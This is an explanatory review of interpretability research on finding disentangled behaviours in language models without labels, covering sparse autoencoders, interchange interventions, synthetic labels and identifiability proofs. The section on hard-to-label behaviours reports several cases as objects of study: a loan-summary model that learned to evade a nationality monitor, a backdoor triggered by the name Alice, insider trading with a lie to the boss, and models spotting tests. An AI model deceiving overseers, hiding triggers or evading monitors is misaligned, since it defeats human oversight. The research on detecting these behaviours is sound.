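# Can unsupervised methods find disentangled behaviours in language models when no labelled data exists?

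## What it means to disentangle a behaviour, with and without labels

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of every possible next token. Interpretability is the study of how the network computes these probabilities from the text. One aim is to find the part of the computation that controls a single behaviour, where a behaviour is any regularity in the model's output, such as recalling a city's continent, flattering the user or pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers who found that part could explain the behaviour, detect it, and strengthen or weaken it without disturbing the rest of the model.

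Many methods for disentangling a language model's behaviours learn from examples that people have labelled. Unsupervised methods learn only from the model's internal numbers, which makes them attractive when no labelled examples exist.

### Activations, neurons and directions

For each token, every layer of a model produces a vector of numbers, called the activation. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, that vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its own output to the vector it receives, so the activation at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

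Looking for a concept in a single neuron, one entry of the vector, mostly fails. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. No one description fits such a neuron, and switching it off risks disturbing all three. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they are common.

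One explanation is that a model may keep track of more concepts than its activations have entries, in which case the concepts cannot each have their own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. Each concept can still have its own direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Because only a few concepts are active on any given token, the small overlaps between these directions rarely cause problems. The superposition hypothesis is that models store concepts in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small artificial networks do. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites work in which polysemantic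 neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Superposition goes together with a second assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations. In its strong form the hypothesis makes an activation $h$ approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the direction of one concept and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the current text expresses it. The idea is older than today's models. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces it to word embeddings, in which adding and subtracting the vectors of words gave meaningful results. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weaker claim, that some concepts are directions, and substantial evidence against the claim that all are. The days of the week, for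 instance, lie around a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

A feature is a direction or a subspace (the plane or larger space that several directions span) that someone proposes represents one concept or behaviour. Experiments are needed to test whether it does. The quickest experiment is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. Researchers have steered models with directions for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge.

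### Moving Paris to Asia

Steering shows that a direction has an effect, but showing that it has only one effect takes a more careful test. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts about cities and other entities, gives a worked example of such a test.

Given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", Llama2-7B answers "Europe". Suppose someone claims that a certain subspace, halfway up the model and at the last token of the city's name, is the feature for a city's continent. To test the claim, run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation at the last token of "Tokyo". Now run the Paris prompt and stop at the same layer. Take out the part of the Paris activation that lies in the subspace, put in the corresponding part of the Tokyo activation, leave everything else as it was, and let the remaining layers finish. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are perpendicular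 unit vectors that span the subspace, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{Paris}} - W^\top W h_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W h_{\text{Tokyo}} .$$

This operation, called an interchange intervention, sets a feature to the value it takes on another input. The experimenter then reads the changed output. If the model now answers "Asia", the subspace encodes the continent, or at least enough information to determine it.

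The other half of the test repeats the swap on the prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the subspace also carries the language, so the feature is not disentangled even though it controls the continent. A feature is disentangled only if changing it alters the target behaviour and leaves other behaviours as they were.

Either half of the test is easy to pass alone. Swapping all 4,096 entries changes Paris's continent to Asia, but also changes its language to Japanese. Swapping a direction that the model doesn't use keeps the language French, but the continent also stays Europe. Passing both halves is harder, and sometimes may be impossible because of the model itself. Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but none of the five supervised methods they tried could cleanly separate its language from its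 country, because changing one also changed the other. So a failure to disentangle two things does not by itself show that the method was at fault.

*MIB*, another benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the usual reason for borrowing a value from Tokyo instead of adding some large vector, which would also change the answer. The model really produces the borrowed value on some input, whereas a steering vector can push activations to values that no text would produce. What the model does with such activations may reveal little about how it normally works.

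### A sparse autoencoder, and why its latents have no names

In the example, the subspace was given. In practice it has to come from a featurizer, a map from activations to a set of candidate features. The map can be as simple as a rotation of the coordinate axes. The best-known unsupervised featurizer is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model's weights.

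An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Each latent has a row of $W_e$, the direction used to read its value from the activation, and a column of $W_d$, the direction it adds to the decoded activation. To steer with a latent, one can fix its value and decode, or add its column of $W_d$ to the activation. The SAE that Huang and colleagues trained on Llama2-7B had 16,384 latents for activations with 4,096 entries.

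With so many latents, good reconstruction by itself is worthless. Two latents per entry, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, would be enough to copy the activation straight through and explain nothing. So training minimises a loss with two terms, here in the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used in early work on language models:

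$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latents, which penalises each active latent and so encourages the SAE to represent any one activation with only a few. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but a count gives gradient descent no useful gradient. With the sum, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every latent and lengthening the writing directions to compensate, so the length of those directions is fixed. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second term relative to the first. Raising it makes the SAE discard more information, while lowering it makes the latents harder to interpret.

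Sparsity is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a method that makes it prefer some solutions to others. Locatello and colleagues published an impossibility theorem in 2018 showing that some such assumption is unavoidable. SAEs rely on the hypothesis that if activations are sums of a few directions out of many, the sparsest dictionary will contain the directions the model uses.

The loss is computed from the activation, its reconstruction and the latents, with no term for continents or any other concept. Shuffling the numbering of all 16,384 latents would not change it. Training therefore produces a numbered list of latents, which researchers name afterwards. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual ways to name a latent: collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common, or intervening along its writing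 direction and watching the output. Some latents may have no sensible name, and a concept one cares about may have no latent of its own. The list is also not very stable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents match.

### Learning the direction from labelled examples

A supervised method starts from a chosen concept, such as the continent a city is in. The simplest is a linear probe, which is fitted to activations for many cities, each labelled with its continent, to find a direction (or one per continent) that predicts the label. The label names the direction. But a probe finds what correlates with the continent, and a model can contain information that it does not use when it answers.

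Distributed alignment search (DAS) deals with this by building the interchange intervention into training. Each training example is a counterfactual pair of inputs, such as a Paris prompt and a Tokyo prompt, together with the output that should follow if only the continent were swapped. DAS adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until swaps in it produce "Asia" where "Asia" is the expected answer. Huang and colleagues added a version that also trains on the other half of the test, which requires "French" to stay "French" after the swap. DAS needs richer labels than a probe does, because knowing that Tokyo is in Asia is not enough without a set of prompts in which the continent varies and the right answer for each swap.

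Supervised methods require somebody to think of the concept first, and to think of it correctly. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. One research group had assumed that the model represented black pieces and white pieces, but later work found that it represented "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", so its description of the board switched at every turn. An unsupervised search doesn't require such a guess in advance. However, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared probes with several kinds of SAE on known concepts, and advise supervised methods for anyone who already knows what to look for.

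### Three places where labels enter

The distinction between supervised and unsupervised methods is less clear than the names suggest, because studies can use labels for more than training. They can use training labels to learn features, selection labels to choose among the learned features, and scoring labels to grade the chosen ones.

Huang and colleagues list the SAE's supervision as "None" in their results, which is accurate about training. But the test needs a feature for the continent, and the SAE's 16,384 latents have no names. So for each attribute, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the labelled value from the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the latents whose weights exceeded a threshold. They chose the strength of the penalty by trying several settings on another set of labelled examples. They applied the same procedure to principal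 component analysis (PCA), a much older unsupervised technique that rotates the axes so that the first few capture most of the variation.

| Method in the RAVEL test | Training labels | Selection labels | Scoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Expected output after each swap | Test scores on a development set fix the size of the subspace | Expected outputs on new swaps |
| Linear probe (an adversarial variant) | The attribute's value for each entity | Test scores on a development set fix the size of the subspace | Expected outputs on new swaps |
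| PCA | None | Attribute values pick the axes; development scores tune the choice | Expected outputs on new swaps |
| SAE | None | Attribute values pick the latents; development scores tune the choice | Expected outputs on new swaps |

Using labels this way is legitimate, because the benchmark compares ways of making features, and some procedure has to match features to attributes. But a good score for an SAE would show only that a useful latent exists and that labels can locate it, which is a weaker result than finding the behaviour without labels. The SAE's training data also depended partly on knowledge of the task, since Huang and colleagues drew it from Wikipedia sentences that mention the entities in their training set.

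A person can select a latent without a labelled dataset by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and deciding that it is "about Asia", for example. They are still judging what the latent means, but they do so later and on far fewer examples. This may save a lot of work, and it may be all that a practical user needs, but someone must be able to recognise the behaviour on sight.

Scoring labels don help a method find anything, so a study can use them and still call its method unsupervised. But without them an experimenter can't run the Paris test, which requires knowing that Tokyo is in Asia and that Parisians speak French. Labels for the target concept alone are not enough. Mueller, Lee and colleagues used sentences labelled for four concepts at once, including tense and sentiment, and found that most SAE latents tracked just one of the four. When they steered with the best latent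 for a concept, however, several concepts often changed together. They could detect this only because they also had labels for the concepts that were supposed to stay the same.

Whether unsupervised methods can find disentangled behaviours without labelled data therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether training without labels produces, among thousands of candidates, a feature that controls one behaviour and no other. The second is how anyone would identify that feature and establish that it is the right one. The second question is easy to answer for the continents of cities, but it may be the harder of the two for a hidden goal that nobody has yet described.

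## Why many behaviours cannot be turned into a labelled dataset

Cities are easy to label by continent because an atlas lists the answers, but no similar reference exists for flattery or hidden goals. Different behaviours lack different things needed for a labelled dataset, so it helps to start with everything the Paris test relied on.

### What a supervised method needs

Building a dataset for a supervised method such as DAS has five requirements. Researchers have to name the attribute to isolate, here the continent. They have to list the other attributes that should stay fixed, because an unlisted attribute can change without anyone noticing. They need counterfactual pairs, such as a Paris prompt and a Tokyo prompt, and an output they can check, ideally a single word such as "Asia". The model also has to show the behaviour reliably already. If Llama2-7B couldn't reliably place Paris in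 Europe, a failed swap would be no evidence against the feature.

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL, the benchmark behind the Paris test, around five types of entity, each with at least 500 instances, four attributes and 50 prompt templates. To test methods on Llama2-7B, they kept only the entities and templates on which that model was most accurate.

| Entity type | Some of its attributes | Entities: full dataset / kept | Templates: full dataset / kept |
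|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, language, latitude | 3,552 / 800 | 150 / 90 |
| Nobel laureate | Field, birth year, gender | 928 / 600 | 100 / 60 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense | 986 / 600 | 60 / 40 |
| Physical object | Colour, size, texture | 563 / 400 | 60 / 40 |
| Occupation | Duty, industry, work location | 799 / 400 | 50 / 30 |

Huang and colleagues could reach these numbers because lists of cities, laureates, verb forms and occupations already existed online. Such lists also make pairs easy to label, because the expected answer after a swap is either Tokyo's value or Paris's, and both are in the list. The 800 cities therefore gave about 15,000 test swaps on cities held out from training. Some labels still took judgement. They accepted latitudes within two degrees of the truth, and they read the model's definitions of verbs by hand to check whether they made sense.

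Few behaviours come with this much data. In their survey of causal interpretability, Mueller and colleagues warn that supervised searches can overfit when too few examples show the behaviour.

### Behaviours without a name or a definition

The most basic obstacle is that people can't label a behaviour they haven't thought of. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Someone who had planned labels for discrimination in advance would probably have searched for mentions of nationality and marked these summaries as non-discriminatory.

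If nobody has imagined a behaviour, there are no labels to train on and no dataset for selecting among a method's results. Labels for scoring can still be made after the behaviour is found. For example, if a label-free search found a feature for harsher language about some applicants, a reader might recognise it and then build a labelled test for it. Unsupervised methods have the most to offer for behaviours that nobody has imagined. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues make the related criticism that supervision favours simple concepts people know how to annotate.

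Other behaviours have names, but their definitions leave some cases unclear. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish something. This is hard to apply to some answers in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. In one prompt, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered with a thriller scene that describes the agent's posture and tone of voice as he gives the President his word that all is well. The answer is dishonest under MASK's rules, but it is unclear whether a model playing a liar deceives anyone, since an actor who lies on stage does not.

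Labellers can still agree on clear cases of a vaguely defined behaviour, and those cases may be enough for training and selection. Vagueness affects scoring more, because a method's score depends on how the experimenters label the disputed cases.

### Behaviours that people cannot judge

A behaviour can be clearly defined and still be hard to label because the facts needed to apply the definition are unavailable. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so labelling one requires knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once a message said it could stop role-playing. One reading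 is that being told it was Qwen changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim was an honest mistake rather than a lie.

One workaround is to read the model's written reasoning and label a reply deceptive when the reasoning includes a stated intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, but it labels a deceptive reply honest whenever the intent is unstated. A detector that only recognised stated intent would therefore get a perfect score on these labels. Labelling known falsehoods instead of deception doesn't help much either, because whether a falsehood is "known" again depends on the model's beliefs.

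When people can't judge a behaviour, they can't label examples of it for training, selection or scoring. An unsupervised method can still be trained, but nobody can confirm that the latent it finds for a behaviour such as lying is the right one.

### Behaviours that are hard to produce or isolate

Smith and colleagues also mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The researchers knew the trigger because they had chosen it. Anyone else testing the model would see only ordinary answers, and so have no positive examples for training, selection or scoring, until they happened to use the name Alice.

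A behaviour that is merely rare poses a less serious problem than one whose trigger is unknown. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using one to ten positive examples. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. This gain mostly disappeared with 50 or more positives.

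So a few caught examples can help a lot in training. But only the training labels were scarce in this experiment. Half of each test set was positive examples, so there were plenty of labels for scoring. The dishonest examples came from MASK, whose labels Smith and colleagues dispute. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out.

Long outputs also make behaviours harder to label. In a scenario that several deception studies use, a model plays a trading bot, receives an inside tip, trades on it against company policy, and later has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. The label applies to the whole exchange. To train DAS on it, an experimenter would have to decide at which token to make the swap and what text should follow, although an honest report could take countless forms. Long outputs therefore rule out counterfactual training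 labels and the exact scoring that RAVEL uses. A person or another language model can still grade the finished exchange, and these simpler labels are enough to train a probe, choose a latent or score a method roughly.

To isolate a behaviour, contrasting examples must also differ only in that behaviour, and they often differ in other ways. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went" as a contrasting pair for formality. The two prompts also differ in recipient and medium, and probably in the length of the answer they produce. If labels from such pairs are used to train or select a feature, the result can be a feature for any of these differences.

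More careful writing would fix the email, but some attributes cannot vary alone even in principle. When an experimenter swaps France for Japan in the Paris activation, RAVEL's expected answer for the continent is still "Europe". No city is in both Japan and Europe, so a model that sensibly updates the continent to match the country fails the test. The scoring labels are doubtful in such cases. Neither latitude nor longitude determines the other, yet none of the five supervised methods could separate them in Llama2-7B, which suggests that the model itself entangles them.

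Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written a given prompt. It very often answered an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK prompts, but seldom did for prompts from real applications. Larger and newer models generally found MASK's scenarios less plausible. The question itself may arouse suspicion, so the result doesn't prove that the models had noticed anything while answering the original prompts. If they do notice, the labels in a dataset of test prompts accurately describe how a model acts when it thinks it is being watched. This undermines training, selection and scoring for anyone who cares about behaviour in ordinary use.

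### Labels for less than a cent

One strong objection is that language models can now write labelled examples of almost anything that has a name, so labels may be missing only because nobody has made the effort to generate them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) report a cost below $0.00006 per generated example in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and steering open-ended concepts, and use 144 training examples per concept. That is less than one cent per concept, or about $140 for the 16,000 concepts they released data for. The true cost should be lower, since half the examples are negatives that the concepts share.

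To make positive examples of a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a small commercial language model picks a genre (text, code or mathematics) and works the concept into its responses to ordinary instructions. The model under study produces the negative examples by answering instructions with no concept added. The best supervised methods trained on such examples beat SAEs at both detecting and steering concepts, though several others steered worse than SAEs.

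The best-known pipeline for character traits, introduced by Anthropic researchers in 2025, produces persona vectors, and other groups have since reused the method. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) starts from a single adjective, such as "playful" or "acerbic". A language model writes a one-sentence description of the trait, five pairs of instructions (one to show the trait, one to avoid it) and a grading rubric. Answering 240 questions under each of the ten instructions gives 2,400 responses. After filtering, the trait's vector is the mean activation over the responses that show the trait minus the mean over those that don't. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adapts the method to eight traits associated with mental-health crises, using 40 questions per trait and a language model to grade each answer from 0 to 100.

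A word such as "bank" has no natural pair of contrasting answers, unlike a question about refusal, which can be answered by refusing or complying. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) still builds a contrast for single words automatically from WordNet, a database of word meanings, without handwritten examples.

Generated labels remove some obstacles. Long outputs are no longer much of a problem for training probes, because the behaviour requested from the generator serves as the label for the whole text. Accidental confounds also become easier to avoid. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where contrasting "young woman" with "old man" produced a direction for age that also changed gender. Asking the language model for balanced pairs reduces this problem, but only if someone has thought to balance gender.

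Language models can also expand a small set of real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had one write new spam based on one to ten real messages. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped the best probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the generator's style.

Generating examples doesn't remove the other obstacles. A generator needs a name or description to start from, so it can't supply examples of a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a list of 16,000 concepts that consists of automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, so an unsupervised method had already proposed what to label. A generator also can't guess an unknown trigger or settle whether role-play is deception. And when a language model invents a scenario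 to provoke bad behaviour, the model under study may still recognise it as a test.

### Examples of a behaviour, or of its description

Even when a language model can generate the examples, a classifier may be able to label them from their words alone. Wu and colleagues tested a baseline that only counts the words in a text and doesn't use the model's activations. It detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.914, against 0.942 for the best method. They attribute its success to statistical biases in text written by language models. This may be harmless for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, since mentioning the bridge is most of the concept. It is more worrying for behaviours that depend on intent, where either the telltale words or the behaviour can occur without the other.

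Pipelines that generate text pairs can make the wording signal a trait more strongly than necessary. *Curveball Steering* (2026) prompts for a formal, unembellished response at the low end of each trait and for language that "strongly signals" the trait at the high end. The resulting pairs differ in emphasis as well as in the trait, so a direction computed from them may partly represent emphatic writing.

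Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured the gap between description and behaviour more directly. Four language models wrote conversations for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could lead to someone's injury, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, as it processed these conversations, and tested them on conversations from other sources. When the four models were given only a definition and one contrasting example, the instruction probe trained on 590 conversations reached an average AUROC of 0.71. The same kind of probe reached 0.98 when trained on data from the test sources, so the activations contained information that the probe hadn't learned to find from the generated examples.

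The reason seems to be that a model can fail to follow an instruction in many unrelated ways. It can refuse without cause, drift away from a document it was supposed to use, contradict that document, or embellish a story. A probe needed only about 11 generated examples of one kind of failure to get halfway to its best performance on that kind. But when Checkervarty repeated the experiment with real examples, a probe trained on one kind typically scored 0.59 on the others, not far above chance, compared with 0.87 for high-stakes situations. A generator can easily write examples of every kind of failure once somebody has listed the kinds. Behaviours that nobody has thought of are therefore a problem even within a familiar concept.

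Generated text can also miss properties that are hard to put into words. To study how a model decides dilemmas, *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained classifiers on imitations of the model's reasoning. A second model wrote these from a description of the first model's style and real excerpts. On 35 real cases, the classifiers could detect the decision as it unfolded in the reasoning, but they provided no information about it before the reasoning began. The paper attributes this failure to a difference in texture between the imitations and the model's own reasoning.

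The method for extracting persona vectors largely avoids this mismatch, because the model under study writes the responses itself. But the model is instructed to display the trait, so the problem of role-play returns. A model told to be evil may just be acting, and its activations may have little in common with those of a model that causes harm for its own reasons. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, "evil" was also the only trait for which fewer than five responses were left on one side of the contrast after filtering, so its vector had to come from the unfiltered responses.

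Better generators may narrow these gaps, but checking this requires test labels that don't come from the generator. Checkervarty could tell that 0.71 was a poor score because independent test sets existed. In those sets, two language-model judges had to agree on the instruction labels, and people checked 30–40% of the examples by hand. Nobody has such a test set for a hidden goal that appears only when the model believes it is unobserved, so a perfect score on generated examples would show only that a method can recognise what the generator wrote.

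## What can be proved about search without labels

A search without labels can succeed only if something in the data distinguishes the right features from the wrong ones. Mathematicians can study whether anything does without training a model. Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix them uniquely, up to order and scale. Order and scale don't matter because swapping latent 12 with latent 900, or doubling a latent while halving its writing direction, leaves every concept intact. Mixing two concepts does matter, and without further assumptions nobody can rule it out from the data alone.

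### Two Gaussians and a 45-degree turn

Suppose that two hidden factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, determine everything that varies in a set of pictures, for example the size and the brightness of a shape. The factors are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right).$$

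The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and read off new coordinates:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Rotating the axes doesn't change any point's distance from the origin, so $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$ and the new coordinates have the same density as the old ones. They are therefore also independent standard Gaussians. But each new coordinate mixes the two old ones, so raising $z_1$ by 1 raises $u_1$ by about 0.71 and lowers $u_2$ by the same amount.

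Imagine two machines that make the pictures. One samples $z_1$ and $z_2$ and renders them as size and brightness. The other samples $u_1$ and $u_2$, rotates them back by 45 degrees, and renders the result the same way. Both machines produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that recovers size and brightness has disentangled the first machine's factors but completely entangled the second's, and it is impossible to tell from any number of pictures which machine made them.

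The problem extends beyond the Gaussian, although rotation does not preserve every distribution. If two factors were uniform between 0 and 1, for example, their samples would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would visibly turn it into a diamond. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019, first circulated in 2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general result. For any two or more independent factors $z$ that have a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although almost everywhere each output of $f$ depends on every input.

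The proof bends the square into a round cloud before turning it:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes every factor uniform. Call this map $g$.
2. Replace each percentile by the Gaussian value at that percentile. Call this map $h$.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian cloud with a matrix $A$ that has no zero entries.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

The whole map is $f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g$. Only the rotation $A$ mixes the factors, because every other step acts on each factor separately. The last step returns the factors to their original distribution, and there are infinitely many suitable rotations.

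The theorem applies to arbitrary ways of generating data. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, and Locatello and colleagues say explicitly that success in practice remains possible. Under the theorem, success requires a method with an inductive bias that singles out one solution, and data for which that solution is the true one.

The theorem also assumes that the method can only observe. Someone with a language model can intervene on its activations, which provides information that a collection of activations doesn't contain. Standard SAE training doesn't use that information.

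### Twelve thousand models and no way to choose

To see how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained six unsupervised methods on seven datasets of simple pictures, such as shapes, toys and cars. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (ten here) and rebuilds the picture from them. They differed in the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The researchers tried six strengths for each penalty and 50 random seeds for each setting, which produced over 12,000 models. They knew the factors behind the pictures, so they could score the models on six measures of disentanglement.

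The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, the seed made enough difference that a run with a bad setting beat a run with a good one.

Some of these models separated the factors fairly well, so the practical problem was identifying them. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, were not consistently related to disentanglement. Settings that had worked on labelled data were only a little more useful. When researchers chose a setting by its score on one dataset and retrained the model with a new seed, the new model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset and measure. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also differed, close to the 50% expected by chance.

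These were small image networks from 2018, and the ranges of penalty strength were fixed in advance, so the percentages are weak evidence about SAEs on language models. The selection problem applies more readily, because someone also has to pick out the useful latents of an SAE.

### Assumptions that make the answer unique

The general proof needs to bend the square, so it does not apply when the data are restricted to a linear mixture of the factors. The coordinates of a point are independent inside the square but not inside the diamond, where a point at the extreme left or right must have a vertical coordinate of zero. Only the original axes, up to order, sign and scale, make the coordinates independent again. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds such axes, and Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that they are identifiable when the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. This guarantee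 generally does not hold when the mixing is nonlinear.

Language models meet these conditions only in part. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, their activations are linear mixtures of concepts. Independence is much less plausible, since knowing that a city's language is Japanese almost determines its country. Standard ICA also needs at least as many measurements as sources, but under superposition a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

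#### Sparsity

Dictionary learning, the older theory behind SAEs, assumes sparsity instead of independence. When each activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, the directions are identifiable if they are close enough to perpendicular, a condition called low coherence.

A small example shows why the angles matter. Suppose a model has a direction $\phi_1$ for "red" and a direction $\phi_2$ for "square", at right angles and each of length 1. Let $\phi_3 = (\phi_1 + \phi_2)/\sqrt2$ be a third direction halfway between them. An activation for a red square could then be either

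$$h = \phi_1 + \phi_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad h = \sqrt2\,\phi_3 .$$

The usual SAE penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes, is 2 when separate "red" and "square" latents describe a red square, and about 1.41 when a single "red square" latent does. If red things are often square, an SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by using one for "red square", even if the language model handles the two concepts separately. Steering with that latent would change colour and shape together.

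Barez and colleagues think that high coherence is probably unavoidable in large language models, because the models' features are correlated and their internal structure is complicated. They describe a possible remedy from 2026, which fine-tunes the language model together with an SAE while pushing the SAE's writing directions towards right angles to each other. This makes the features identifiable, but they are features of the modified model. That is a drawback for someone investigating a hidden goal in the original, since the fine-tuning might alter the behaviour under study.

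*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a weaker requirement than recovering a model's true concepts, because nobody can check whether an SAE has recovered them without knowing what they are. It calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, would yield approximately the same latents up to order and sign. Researchers can estimate this agreement on real data without labels, and runs of ordinary SAEs often disagree.

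*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that agreement between runs is necessary for recovering true concepts, but it isn't sufficient. PCA gives essentially the same axes every time on the same data, yet an axis of greatest variance need not correspond to one concept. Similarly, a perfectly stable SAE could produce the "red square" latent on every run.

#### Pairs that differ in a few unknown ways

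Pairs of inputs provide more information than single inputs. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". They differ in attractiveness, colour and material, but not in shape or object. Using such a pair only requires assuming that some concepts changed and others didn't, without labelling which.

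A sparse shift autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the two activations instead of the activations themselves. Anything that both texts share cancels out. If activations are linear in the concepts, so that $z = Ac$ for a vector of concepts $c$, then

$$\tilde z - z = A(\tilde c - c),$$

and only the concepts that changed contribute. The autoencoder has to reconstruct this difference while using as few latents as possible.

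The rotated Gaussians show why this helps. Suppose that in each pair either $z_1$ or $z_2$ changes, but never both. On the original axes, every difference has one non-zero coordinate. After a 45-degree turn, every difference has two. The rotation that was invisible in single samples now doubles the number of active latents, so the sparsest solution recovers the true axes. Joshi and colleagues prove a general version of this, building on earlier work. It needs four conditions:

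- **Linearity.** The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- **Enough room.** The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activation has entries.
- **Full coverage.** The changes span every direction in the space of varying concepts, so that no combination of concepts stays fixed in all the pairs.
- **Separate changes.** For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them include changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

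The last condition allows correlated concepts, and it can hold even if all but one of the varying concepts change in every pair. But it excludes concepts that always change together, and it nearly excludes concepts as closely linked as a city's country and continent.

The condition about room is harder to meet with natural text. Joshi and colleagues suggest forming pairs by drawing any two prompts from a dataset. But two random sentences from Wikipedia differ in almost every respect, and the number of concepts that vary across a whole dataset could easily exceed a few thousand. More carefully matched pairs would reduce that number, but choosing them requires some idea of what should vary. A hidden behaviour that appears in none of the texts wouldn't be among the varying concepts.

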